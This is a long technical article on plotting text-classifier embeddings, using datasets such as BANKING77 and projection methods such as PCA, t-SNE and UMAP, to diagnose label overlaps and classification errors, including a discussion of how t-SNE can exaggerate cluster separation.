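# Mapping a text classifier's embeddings to find label overlaps, outliers and the causes of errors

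## Why all the labels are put on one map

A text classifier is a model that assigns each text one label from a fixed set. A bank might use one to sort customers' messages into several dozen labels, such as "card lost" or "failed top-up", so that its software can reply accordingly. Before it picks a label, the classifier turns the text into an embedding, a long vector of numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, so a program can plot thousands of labelled texts as points on a flat map, with similar texts close together. People who build classifiers use such maps to find labels that overlap, texts that lie far from other texts with the same label, and the causes of groups of errors. *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets* (Battogtokh, Xing and colleagues, 2024) presents SemLa (short for Semantic Landscape), a tool of this kind for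 classifiers with dozens of similar labels or more.

Large language models can also sort texts, often without training on the task, but they have not displaced small trained classifiers. According to *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), a trained model with under half a billion parameters has the highest accuracy on most tasks with labelled examples. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) recommends a trained classifier when the labels are stable, traffic is heavy and answers must be fast. It recommends a language model when the labels keep changing, because a trained classifier scores 0% on a new app whose labels were not in its training data.

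### From a text to a label

*Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) includes examples from its dataset, BANKING77. In one, a customer writes to a bank, "Tell me why my topup wouldn't go through?" The message's gold label, meaning its label in the annotated data, is "failed top-up".

Suppose the classifier is built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. *Masked Language Models*, a chapter of the textbook by Dan Jurafsky and James Martin, describes the steps. The program splits the message into tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts one extra token in front. At each layer, BERT's encoder computes a new vector for every token, using information from the other tokens. The last layer's vector for the extra token is the embedding, which represents the whole message. In the large version of BERT, it has 1,024 numbers.

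The last part of the classifier is the classification head. In its simplest form it is a table of weights $W$ with 1,024 rows and one column for each label, so 77 columns here. Multiplying the embedding $h$ by $W$ gives 77 scores, and the softmax function converts these into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$y = \mathrm{softmax}(hW)$$

The label with the largest share is the predicted label. If "failed top-up" gets 0.70 and "reverted top-up" 0.20 (invented figures), the classifier correctly picks "failed top-up". During training, a program measures how far $y$ is from the gold label on each example and adjusts $W$, usually along with some of the encoder's weights, to shrink the gap. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported in *BERT* that a pretrained model needed only one additional output layer to achieve state-of-the-art results on a wide range of tasks.

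The head receives only the embedding, so two messages with the same embedding get the same label, however different their wording. If the encoder doesn't preserve the difference between a failed top-up and a reverted one, no choice of $W$ can recover it. Examining the embeddings can therefore help explain a classifier's errors.

### Labels that are close in meaning

BANKING77 is a standard example of fine-grained classification, in which many labels are close in meaning. It contains 13,083 customer queries about banking, sorted under 77 labels. The label "reverted top-up" is for top-ups that seemed to succeed before the money disappeared again, so it differs only slightly from "failed top-up". Key words are not much help in telling labels apart. For example, the query "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" contains "lost card", but its gold label is "link to existing card".

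Two other datasets have fewer labels per domain and many more domains. CLINC150, from *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019), contains requests written by paid crowd workers, ranging from bank transfers to jokes about politicians. HWU64, from *Benchmarking Natural Language Understanding Services for building Conversational Agents* (Liu, Eshghi and colleagues, 2019), contains requests people would make of a home robot.

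| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Domains | Average words per text | Pairs of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 13,083 | 77 | 1 | 12 | 2,926 |
| CLINC150 | 23,700 | 150 | 10 | 8 | 11,175 |
| HWU64 | 25,716 | 64 | 18 or 21 | 7 | 2,016 |

Liu and colleagues count 21 domains in HWU64, while Battogtokh and colleagues count 18. Researchers also differ on whether the multi-domain sets are fine-grained. Casanueva and colleagues call them coarser than BANKING77, while SemLa's designers use all three as fine-grained examples. Overall, the multi-domain sets are surely easier to sort, since a question about the weather looks nothing like a request for music. But labels within a domain can still be very close. For example, HWU64 has separate labels for setting, deleting and looking up a calendar event.

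### What accuracy and a confusion table leave out

The usual first measure of a classifier is accuracy, the share of test texts whose predicted label matches the gold label. A recent system, *DeepOpen* (2026), gets 2,899 of BANKING77's 3,080 test queries right, or 94.12%. A fine-tuned BERT reached 93.66% in 2020, so accuracy on this benchmark has risen slowly.

A practitioner can use accuracy to rank models and decide whether one is good enough to release, but not to find the 181 errors. A bank would also want to know whether the errors are concentrated in a few labels or spread across many, which accuracy doesn't show. BANKING77 has 40 test queries for each of its 77 labels, so a classifier would score the same 94.12% whether it failed on every query under four labels and on 21 of the 40 under a fifth, or made 181 errors scattered across all 77.

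The figure also depends on the gold labels being right, and *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) notes that critics have questioned some of those in BANKING77. The choice of test texts matters too. Larson and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on CLINC150 with an extra label for requests that fit none of the 150 labels. It classified 96.9% of the ordinary requests correctly but recognised only 40.3% of those that fit no label, and gave each of the others one of the 150 labels.

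A confusion table gives more detail. It lists each pair of gold and predicted labels with its number of errors, so a practitioner can sort it and start with the most frequent confusions. (A confusion matrix shows the same counts as a grid.) This works well when there are many errors and few labels. With 77 labels, there are 5,852 ways to mistake one for another, and 181 errors can fill at most 181 of them, so at least about 97% of the possible rows are zero. In the BANKING77 classifier that Battogtokh and colleagues examined, the most frequent confusion happened three times, which is little evidence for a diagnosis.

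A confusion table counts errors but doesn't show what caused them. *High-quality Conversational Systems* (2022) describes a sentence with the gold label "topup_transfer_charge" that a classifier put under "transfer_fee_charged". The table would only add one to the error count for that pair, and a practitioner might suspect a careless annotator or too few training texts. The paper's interpretation is that nobody can tell how the two labels are meant to differ. A plot of the embeddings of their training texts showed the two poorly separated, and the paper suggests merging the labels or dividing them differently. A confusion table also omits pairs of labels that the classifier only narrowly told apart, which may be the next to cause errors.

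### Two labels at a time

DeepNLPVis, a visual tool that Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification*, built for debugging classifiers, makes a method out of comparing labels in pairs. The user looks at a confusion matrix and picks two labels, $p$ and $q$. The tool then removes the influence of all the others by computing a new score for each text,

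$$s = \frac{s_p}{s_p + s_q},$$

where $s_p$ and $s_q$ are the classifier's original scores for the two labels. A value near 1 means a confident choice of $p$, a value near 0 a confident choice of $q$, and 0.5 means confusion. The tool plots the texts of the two labels by this score and shows which words pushed each text towards which label. When the user has finished with one pair, the next pair follows.

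This worked well on the paper's two tasks. One had two labels (positive and negative film reviews), and the other had four (world, sports, business and science/technology news), which form six pairs. The expert who tried the news classifier started with the worst pair, business and technology, and found that the word "google" was shifting business stories to the technology side.

A set of $n$ labels has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so doubling the labels roughly quadruples the pairs to compare. At one minute each, the 2,926 pairs in BANKING77 would take almost 49 hours, and the 11,175 in CLINC150 more than 186. Battogtokh and colleagues call it infeasible to understand all the key relationships between many labels by comparing pairs, and say they wanted to overcome this limit.

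DeepNLPVis users are meant to choose which pairs of labels to view from the confusion matrix, so they don't have to view every pair. But the matrix is a weak guide when its fullest cell holds three errors. Another shortcut would be to compare only labels from the same domain. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) describes CLINC150 as having 15 labels in each of its ten domains, so this would leave 1,050 pairs to compare. But it would have missed the most frequent confusion that SemLa's designers found on that dataset, between a label about vaccines and one about cancelling reservations.

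The score $s$ can mislead when there are many labels. Suppose the classifier gives a text a probability of 0.90 for some third label, 0.04 for $p$ and 0.02 for $q$. Then $s$ is 0.67, so the text appears to lean towards $p$, even though the classifier gives both labels a low probability. This will be rare with four labels but more common with 77, because 75 of them are outside the chosen pair.

### One space for every label

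SemLa belongs to visual analytics, the field that combines computation with interactive graphics so that a person can steer the analysis. Embeddings are common in this field. *VA + Embeddings STAR* (Huang, Witschard and colleagues, 2023) lists 122 approaches from 2007 to 2023 that compute or display them.

The project began in November 2022, when researchers at King's College London consulted the leader of an industrial AI team with whom they had already worked on explaining fine-grained classifiers. They proposed placing the samples of all labels in the classifier's own embedding space and letting the user move around in it. The first prototype had little more than the map and a list of labels grouped by similarity. When the team leader saw it in January 2023, he or she found the idea promising but the tool not yet sufficient, because it did not explain single predictions or expose the classifier's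 weaknesses. The researchers then added views of individual texts and a sortable confusion table, where a user can click on a pair of labels to see where its texts lie on the map.

When all the labels are on one map, the practitioner doesn't have to guess beforehand which ones to compare. The work grows with the number of texts, and a computer can draw 3,080 points as easily as 300. If five labels overlap, they form one crowded area on the map, whereas a pairwise tool would need ten separate views, all of which the user would have to remember. However, projecting a thousand dimensions onto two always distorts some distances. Such a tool is also useful because, according to *SemLa* (Battogtokh, Davidescu and colleagues, 2024), a classifier with many similar labels is more likely to rely on confounding features, such as a word that happens to be common under a label but isn't what sets that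 label apart.

General tools for plotting embeddings already existed. Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) released *Embedding Projector*, a viewer that draws any set of embeddings in two or three dimensions and lists the nearest neighbours of any point the user clicks. The engineers and researchers they interviewed at Google mainly wanted to check whether neighbouring points were related in meaning. Later viewers handle far more data. Apple's *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) draws four million points smoothly, names clusters automatically and links the map to charts of other data about each text. Its running example is a set of 196,630 wine reviews. Users of these tools can add gold and predicted labels as columns of data, like the price of a wine, but they have to build the error analysis themselves.

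### Where practitioners consult a map

Battogtokh and colleagues also described how the experts they worked with develop a classifier. The experts first collect texts from users' conversations and analyse them by hand for patterns to design the set of labels. They then annotate each text with one label. Next they train several models with different settings, validate them on held-out texts and select one. They debug that model and then deploy it.

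The experts use projections at three of these stages. During the first analysis, they use them alongside topic modelling (the automatic search for themes in a collection of texts) to see what kinds of request there are. During validation, they use them with estimates of how much each word mattered to a prediction, and debugging involves much the same work. Before SemLa, they did this work ad hoc in programming notebooks and spreadsheets.

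During validation, the experts often return to the data because they have found clear annotation mistakes, two labels that should be merged, or one that should be split. After debugging, and even after deployment, they collect more texts and repeat the stages.

A survey by Li and colleagues suggests that more than one team has this need. Of 38 developers and students who worked with language models, 89.5% looked at the training loss to debug a model, and only 34.2% used any tool made for understanding models. Almost four in five struggled to find problems in the training data, such as wrong labels, with the tools they had. Half struggled to work out why a model got particular texts wrong.

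On the first pass, the embeddings have to come from another model because there are no labels yet to train the classifier on. The map at the start of the cycle therefore cannot be the same as the one at the end.

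## Choosing which vectors and which texts to map

A map shows how the model that produced the embeddings arranges the data, whether that model is the classifier itself or a general-purpose embedding model. The two kinds of map look alike, so a practitioner can easily draw a conclusion from one that only the other supports.

The BANKING77 labels "failed top-up" and "reverted top-up" are similar, and a practitioner who maps their texts with a general-purpose model may find them mixed together. The bank's classifier may still tell them apart well, because it was trained to distinguish them. A second map, made with the classifier's embeddings, shows whether it does. If the labels are separate there, the classifier has learned the distinction from its labelled examples. If they are separate on the general map but mixed on the classifier's, that points to a fault in the classifier or its training.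 If they are mixed on both, the labels themselves are suspect, although a general-purpose model can also miss a difference that is plain to any reader.

Sivaraman, Wu and Perer (2022), in *Emblaze*, list ten choices that can change a map of embeddings. Three concern the projection and seven concern the embeddings themselves, including the pretrained model, the fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples of one task), the layer and the random values at the start of training. Their tool plots the same points under several sets of embeddings and animates the change from one to the next. They argue that side-by-side plots become confusing with thousands of points, partly because each plot has its own distortions.

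### Layer, pooling and distance

BERT-base has twelve layers, so you can make at least twelve different maps from one classifier built on it. For error analysis, the last layer is the right default because the classification head uses only that layer's output.

Earlier layers help with the narrower problem of finding where in the network a distinction appears or gets lost. If two labels are separate at layer 9 and mixed at layer 12, the last three layers discarded a difference the model had computed. *TopoAlign* (2026) is a tool for such comparisons, and one of its examples compares layer 3 of a fine-tuned BERT-base with layer 12.

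The lowest layers show little of what a classifier learned from its labels. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues) found that fine-tuning mainly affects the top layers. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) measured how far the centre of each label's embeddings moved when BERT-base was fine-tuned to tag parts of speech. Projected onto two dimensions, the movements ranged from about −3 to 3 in layer 2 and from −12 to 13 in layer 12. A map of layer 2 is therefore close to a map of the model before fine-tuning.

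One result might tempt a practitioner to map layer 9 instead of layer 12. Rathore, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *TopoBERT*, fine-tuned BERT-base to label prepositions by their role in a sentence, such as place or time. They grouped nearby embeddings and gave each group a purity score,

$$p = 1 - \frac{H}{H_{\max}},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the labels in the group (a measure of how mixed they are) and $H_{\max}$ is its value when all labels are equally common. With four possible labels, a group split evenly between two of them scores 0.5, and a group with a single label scores 1. The average purity of the training examples correlated with accuracy on validation examples, most strongly at layer 9, where the correlation was 0.930. But the researchers computed this over successive moments of one training run. Purity and accuracy both climb early in the run and then level off, and any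 two curves of that shape correlate strongly. The figure is weak evidence that layer 9 would be the better guide to a finished classifier's errors.

The next choice is pooling, which turns a text's token vectors into one vector for the whole text. Younes (2025), in *DeformAr*, names the two usual forms in work on text classifiers: the vector of the extra first token, and the average over all tokens. The map should use whichever one the head reads, which in the BERT classifier described earlier is the first token's vector. Suppose the vector for the word "reverted" preserves the difference between the two kinds of top-up, but the first token's vector doesn't. A map of averages could then separate two labels that the classifier confuses. Some implementations also pass the first token's vector through one more small layer before the head, and in those the vector to save is that layer's output.

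The case for averaging the token vectors is stronger when the model has not been fine-tuned, because the first token's vector has not been trained to summarise a text for the task. Models built to produce text embeddings come with a prescribed pooling method, and there is no good reason to use a different one.

That leaves the measure of closeness. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, while cosine similarity depends only on the angle between them and ignores their lengths. If a program first normalises the vectors, dividing each by its own length so that all have length 1, the two measures are linked by

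$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b),$$

and every text has the same nearest neighbours under both. So the real choice is whether to keep the lengths.

There is a case for keeping the embeddings' lengths if the classifier has a linear head. In the simple head described earlier, doubling the length of an embedding doubles every label's score. The winning label stays the same, but the classifier becomes more confident. With two labels, scores of 2 and 1 become shares of 73% and 27%, while scores of 4 and 2 become 88% and 12%. Normalising removes this information about confidence. Zhou and Srikumar used Euclidean distance, which takes length into account, throughout their study. But normalising suits general-purpose embedding models, which developers usually train with cosine similarity in mind.

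In pretrained models such as BERT, even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity because their vectors crowd into a narrow cone, according to earlier work cited by Rathore and colleagues. Subtracting the average vector from every vector before computing cosine similarity makes the differences easier to see. Rescaling every direction to the same spread is riskier after fine-tuning, because training stretches the space along certain directions that carry much of what the model has learned.

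The nine embedding specialists Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed were wary of relying on any fixed measure. Many looked at the nearest neighbours, in the full embedding space, of texts or words they knew well. Doing this for ten minutes with both measures is an easy test to run before drawing a map.

### How fine-tuning rearranges the space

Zhou and Srikumar provide the most direct evidence on how fine-tuning changes these distances. They fine-tuned each of five sizes of BERT on five tasks. To describe the space before and after, they used a program that divides the examples into non-overlapping clusters, each holding only one label. If there is one cluster per label, a linear head can separate the labels. If there are more clusters than labels, some labels are split into several clusters with other labels between them.

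Four of the tasks were about single words or pairs of words. The fifth, TREC-50, was to classify questions under 50 labels. In the smallest model, the questions formed 399 clusters before fine-tuning, about eight per label, and 51 afterwards. A small neural network trained on the embeddings classified 68.1% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning and 84.0% after. With BERT-base, the number of clusters fell from 162 to 51, and accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.4%.

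Fine-tuning on a task also moves its labels apart. For a task with 40 labels for the function of prepositions, the two researchers measured the distance from each label to the nearest other label in BERT-base. Fine-tuning on that task increased all 40 distances, by 5.29 on average. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of BERT-base to tag parts of speech, which puts every preposition under one label. All 40 distances shrank, by 1.68 on average, and accuracy on the preposition task fell from 87.8% without fine-tuning to 83.2%. Embeddings from a classifier trained on other labels are therefore unreliable for checking whether two labels differ, because that training may have removed the difference.

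Fine-tuning doesn't completely erase the pretrained model's arrangement of labels. Zhou and Srikumar compared the distances between all pairs of labels before and after fine-tuning, and found a correlation above 0.5 even in the upper layers. They call this surprisingly high, but a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation. A map of the pretrained model therefore gives only a hint of which labels will end up close together.

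In the extreme case the texts of each label shrink to a single point. Researchers call this neural collapse, and *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) sets out its four properties. The embeddings of each label converge on their average. The averages spread out until all of them are equally far from one another. The head's weights for each label line up with that label's average, and the classifier ends up choosing the label whose average is nearest. With $C$ labels, the cosine between any two averages, measured from their common centre, becomes

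$$-\frac{1}{C-1},$$

or about −0.013 for the 77 labels of BANKING77.

A map of fully collapsed training texts would not show which labels overlap. Each of the 77 labels would be a single dot. In the embeddings, "failed top-up" would be no closer to "reverted top-up" than to a label about exchange rates, so any groups on the map would come from the projection.

Ordinary text classifiers probably don't collapse that far. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) trained BERT-base on two text datasets, one of online comments marked as toxic or not and one of sentence pairs with three labels. They compared the spread within labels to the spread between them, and collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training. *Linguistic Collapse* lists conditions for collapse that would explain this, including that training continues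 well after the classifier stops making errors on its training texts. However, these datasets have far fewer than 77 labels, and the result doesn't show what happens when a fine-grained classifier is trained for much longer than usual.

### Training texts look better separated than they should

Fine-tuning changes the encoder to reduce errors on the training texts. It moves each training text's embedding towards those of other texts with the same gold label, including texts with odd wording and even some that an annotator labelled wrongly. The encoder places new texts using only the general pattern it has learned, so where that pattern is weak, they end up between labels or among texts with a different label.

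*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found an extreme version of this gap. Across various datasets and architectures, collapse occurred reliably on training data in many settings, but not on test data. Zhou and Srikumar measured a milder version in language models. They computed the distance between every pair of labels, once with the training examples and once with the test examples, and correlated the two sets of distances. The results below are for a BERT with four layers.

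| Task | Train–test similarity before fine-tuning | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.96 | 0.72 | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| Grammatical relation | 0.93 | 0.78 | 92.9% | 94.5% |
| Preposition role | 0.84 | 0.54 | 74.2% | 74.6% |
| Preposition function | 0.82 | 0.44 | 86.3% | 85.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the training examples were a good guide to how the labels are arranged among new examples. After fine-tuning, they were a much poorer guide, and in the last task, label distances read off a training map would often be wrong. That task was also the only one in the study where fine-tuning lowered accuracy, which may be a coincidence. All four tasks concern words, because the method needs exactly one cluster per label and the TREC-50 questions never quite met that condition. There is no obvious reason why whole texts should behave differently, but the size of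 the drop could differ.

To find a classifier's weaknesses, the practitioner should map held-out texts, which were not used in training. A map of the training texts would hide many of those weaknesses, and a well-trained classifier makes few errors on them to investigate. A validation set is better for this than the final test set. Once somebody has studied the errors on a set of texts and changed the labels or training data in response, accuracy on those texts is no longer a reliable estimate of how the classifier will do on new ones.

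Pooling held-out embeddings from several classifiers on one map doesn't work, even when labelled texts are scarce and each classifier is trained with a different part of the data held out. Each training run produces a space with its own directions, so the map would mostly group the texts by which classifier embedded them. Runs can also differ in quality. Zhou and Srikumar left the large version of BERT out of their study because its results varied so much between runs.

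Training texts are still useful for comparison. Rathore and colleagues map the training examples and assign each validation example to the group that contains its nearest training neighbour. One use of the word "on", with the gold label "Topic", was placed with training examples labelled "Circumstance", which was also the model's prediction. Every example in that area was the word "on", so the model may have relied on the word itself more than on its context. The researchers also used the purity of the group to guess whether the model was right about a validation example. The examples that this method marked as correct were correct more often than the base rate of nearly 80%, although it missed some correct ones.

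### Classifiers that compare a text with stored examples

Some classifiers store a few labelled examples instead of having a head with a fixed set of weights. They embed each new text and give it the label of the most similar example. SemLa's designers used such a model in their first evaluation, a "5-way 1-shot" BERT, which chooses among five labels at each decision and has one stored example of each. They trained it with the method from *ContrastNet* (2023), which uses contrastive learning to draw embeddings of texts with the same label together and push others apart.

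Here, the classifier decides by closeness in the embedding space, so a map of that space has an unusually direct link to the predictions, but only if it uses the classifier's own measure of closeness. *ContrastNet* picks the stored text with the largest inner product, the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, which depends on length as well as angle. Suppose a query has the vector (1, 0), and two stored examples have (1, 0) and (2, 2). The first is identical to the query, but its inner product is 1 and the second's is 2, so *ContrastNet* picks the second. On a map based on Euclidean distance or cosine, this prediction would look like a software error. If all vectors have the same length, the three measures rank the stored texts in the same order.

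The map also needs to show the stored examples, preferably with their own symbol. A query about a lost card might get the wrong label only because the single stored example of the right label is unusual, and replacing that example would change the prediction without moving the query. The choice of candidate labels matters too. There are almost 20 million ways to choose five of BANKING77's 77 labels, and two labels that overlap on a map of all 77 cause no error when only one of them is a candidate.

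### Prompted language models

As of 2026, many companies classify text by giving a large language model a list of labels and asking it to choose one. If the model's weights are public, the practitioner can run it and save its hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer and position in the text. The last layer's vector just before the answer serves as the embedding, because the model uses it to score the possible first tokens of the answer. The model's output layer serves as the head.

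The vector depends on the whole prompt, so every text needs the same instructions and the same list of labels in the same order. If two label names begin alike, such as "top_up_failed" and "top_up_reverted", the model only has to predict the part they share at the first position of the answer. Their texts may then overlap on the map even if the model goes on to tell them apart. Giving each label its own single-token code avoids this. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the vector also reflects that reasoning, which may differ each time.

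A closed model, which customers can use only through the provider's service, usually gives no access to its hidden states. The practitioner gets a label for each text and has to take the embeddings from another source. *TRACER* (Rida, 2026) uses this approach in a system for cutting costs. The system trains a small classifier to imitate a language model's past answers, without access to the model's internals, and hands texts over to the classifier when the two agree often enough. Rida used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model and represented each text with 1,024 numbers from a separate embedding model, BGE-large-en-v1.5.

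The small classifier gave the same label as Claude on 89.4% of BANKING77's test queries and 93.0% of CLINC150's. So for sorting customers' requests, an outside embedding holds most of the information needed to predict the language model's choices, and a map of those embeddings, coloured by the model's labels, should be a fair guide to where its labels lie. The map would still be wrong for about one BANKING77 query in ten, where the classifier and Claude disagree, and these are likely to be the difficult queries that an error analysis needs to examine.

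The outside embedding is also a better stand-in for some labels than for others. When Rida required 95% agreement, the small classifier handled 96.4% of the texts under "transaction charged twice" in Claude's place, but only 78.2% of those under "card payment not recognised". It accepted "What is the procedure for activating this card?" and left "How do I get started when I get my card?" to Claude, though Claude had given both the same label. Claude also invented seven labels for CLINC150, such as "pause_music", so a practitioner who colours a map only by the official labels would lose the texts with those labels.

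The approach fails on Rida's third task, MNLI, in which the classifier has to decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Rida trained the small classifier on gold labels, which should be easier to learn than a language model's noisier ones. It still did not reach the required agreement in any of the nine set-ups, with up to 10,000 training examples. The label depends on the logical relation between the sentences, but the embedding mostly captures their topic and wording. On a map of such embeddings, the three labels would overlap heavily even if the language model labelled every pair correctly. So when two labels overlap on a map made from outside the language model, the practitioner has to check the model's answers before concluding that it confuses them.

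The table matches the common questions to vectors and texts.

| Question | Vectors to use | Texts to include |
|---|---|---|
| What kinds of request do the data contain? | General-purpose embeddings | All collected texts, labelled or not |
| Are two labels too alike, or did the classifier fail to learn the difference? | General-purpose embeddings and the classifier's own, on two maps | The same held-out texts on both |
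| Which labels does the classifier confuse? | The vectors its head reads | Held-out texts |
| Which training texts may lie behind an error? | The vectors its head reads | Held-out texts over a backdrop of training texts |
| Why did a classifier with stored examples choose this label? | Its own embeddings, with its own measure of closeness | Queries and stored examples |
| How does an open language model arrange the labels? | Hidden states just before the answer | Held-out texts, all with the same prompt |
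| Where do a closed language model's labels lie? | General-purpose embeddings | Texts with the labels the model gave them |

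## Projecting the embeddings and measuring the distortion

At most three points on a sheet of paper can all be equally far apart. Projecting thousands of texts from 1,024 dimensions to two poses the same problem on a larger scale, so every projection distorts some distances. PCA keeps as much of the overall spread as a linear projection to two dimensions can. t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep each text close to its nearest neighbours, and largely do not preserve longer distances.

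### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest and simplest of the three. The program subtracts the average embedding $\bar{x}$ from every embedding. It then finds the direction $u_1$ along which the texts are most spread out, and the direction $u_2$, at right angles to it, with the most remaining spread. A text with embedding $x$ gets the position

$$z = \big(u_1\cdot(x-\bar{x}),\; u_2\cdot(x-\bar{x})\big).$$

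There is no randomness in this, so the same data always give the same map.

A PCA map can't place two texts further apart than they are in the embedding space, but it can place two distant texts on the same spot. A gap between two labels on the map therefore also exists in the embedding space, while an overlap may come from the projection.

PCA software also reports how much of the variance the two directions capture, which is often very little for text. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, mapped 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers. The first two directions captured 6.6% of the variance, and the PCA map was blurry. t-SNE and UMAP maps of the same paragraphs showed clear clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics.

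With many labels, a two-dimensional PCA plot can get worse as the classifier gets better. Under full neural collapse, each label's embeddings shrink to a single point, and these points are equally far apart. For BANKING77's 77 labels, the variance is then spread evenly over 76 directions, so any two of them capture only 2.6% of it. With three labels, two directions capture all of it. PCA is therefore more useful for examining two or three labels closely than for mapping all of them.

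### t-SNE

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. The program starts by turning distances into affinities. For each text $i$, it divides a total affinity of 1 among all the other texts, with closer texts getting more:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

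The width $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly affinity falls with distance. The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each text should have, and the program adjusts each $\sigma_i$ until the entropy of that text's affinities, in bits, equals $\log_2$ of the perplexity. For example, a text with equal affinity to 30 others and none to the rest has a perplexity of exactly 30. $\sigma_i$ ends up smaller for texts in crowded areas than for texts in sparse ones.

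Next, the program combines the two affinities of each pair, so that with $n$ texts

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}.$$

It computes matching affinities for the positions $y_i$ on the map, using a different curve:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}\left(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

This curve falls off more slowly than the first, which leaves room for moderately distant texts to spread out instead of crowding into the middle. Finally, the program moves the points step by step to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the map's affinities are from the original ones:

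$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

A pair of close neighbours has a large $p_{ij}$, so drawing them far apart increases the sum a lot. Pairs with almost no affinity add almost nothing to the sum. They still move apart, because all the $q_{ij}$ add up to 1 and a larger $q_{ij}$ for these pairs leaves less for neighbours. But the exact distance between them has little effect on the sum, so it may not be accurate.

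The step-by-step search can stop at an arrangement that is not the best possible, so the result depends on where the points start. If they start at random positions, changing the seed can change the map. An informed start, such as the PCA map, makes the result more repeatable and usually improves the broad layout.

### UMAP

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) dates from 2018. It first links each text to its $k$ nearest neighbours, a number the user chooses. The weight of a link from text $i$ to text $j$ is

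$$v_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is their distance and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its closest neighbour. The program merges the weights in the two directions into one value $v_{ij}$. It then looks for positions on the map whose own closeness values $w_{ij}$ minimise the cross-entropy

$$\sum_{i<j}\left[v_{ij}\log\frac{v_{ij}}{w_{ij}} + (1-v_{ij})\log\frac{1-v_{ij}}{1-w_{ij}}\right].$$

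The left-hand term pulls linked texts together, and the right-hand term pushes unlinked texts apart. To save time, the program pushes each text away from only a random sample of others at each step, so the seed affects the map even when the starting positions are fixed. A larger $k$ gives more weight to the broad layout and less to fine detail. The minimum distance setting controls how tightly points can pack.

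According to de Bodt and colleagues, UMAP differs from t-SNE mainly in pulling points together more strongly, which makes its clusters tighter. On their Wikipedia maps, UMAP separated the large clusters more clearly, while t-SNE brought out small ones, such as individual countries within the countries topic. This is a reason to start with t-SNE when there are dozens of similar labels.

### Why clusters can look more separate than they are

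Suppose text $i$ has two possible neighbours, $j$ at a squared distance of 1 and $k$ at a squared distance of 4, and that $2\sigma_i^2 = 1$. Now add 100 to both squared distances. The affinity for $j$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{-101}}{e^{-101}+e^{-104}} = \frac{e^{-100}\,e^{-1}}{e^{-100}\left(e^{-1}+e^{-4}\right)} = \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+e^{-4}} \approx 0.95,$$

exactly what it was before. The constant appears in every term and cancels. The affinities have the same entropy too, so the perplexity setting leads to the same $\sigma_i$. t-SNE therefore draws the same map in both cases. But at first $k$ was twice as far away as $j$, and now it is only 1.5% further away (10.20 against 10.05).

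Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, built a general proof on this cancellation. They measured how well separated the groups in a dataset are with the silhouette score. For a text $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other texts in its own group, and $b(i)$ its average distance to the texts in the nearest other group. Its score is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}},$$

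and the score of the dataset is the average over all texts. A score near 1 means tight groups far apart, 0 means hardly any separation, and a negative score means overlap. If all texts with the same label are at a squared distance of 1 from one another and all other pairs at 4, every text scores $(2-1)/2 = 0.5$. Add 100 to every squared distance and the score drops to about 0.015, while the t-SNE map stays the same.

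Bergam and colleagues proved that every clustered dataset has "impostors" of this kind. For any fraction of the original silhouette score, however small, there is a dataset with that score and exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. Even a map with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with a score as close to 0 as you like. The researchers also built an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and its t-SNE map was hard to tell from the original's.

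In the impostor data, every cell has the same nearest neighbours, in the same order, as in the real data. So t-SNE can show which texts are closest to a given text, but the white space around a cluster doesn't measure how much closer they are than other texts.

This may not always be a fault. Differences in length, tone and phrasing that are unrelated to the label can add roughly the same amount to every squared distance when they are spread over hundreds of dimensions. Cancelling that amount then removes noise, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. But a practitioner can't tell from the map whether t-SNE has removed noise or magnified a trivial difference.

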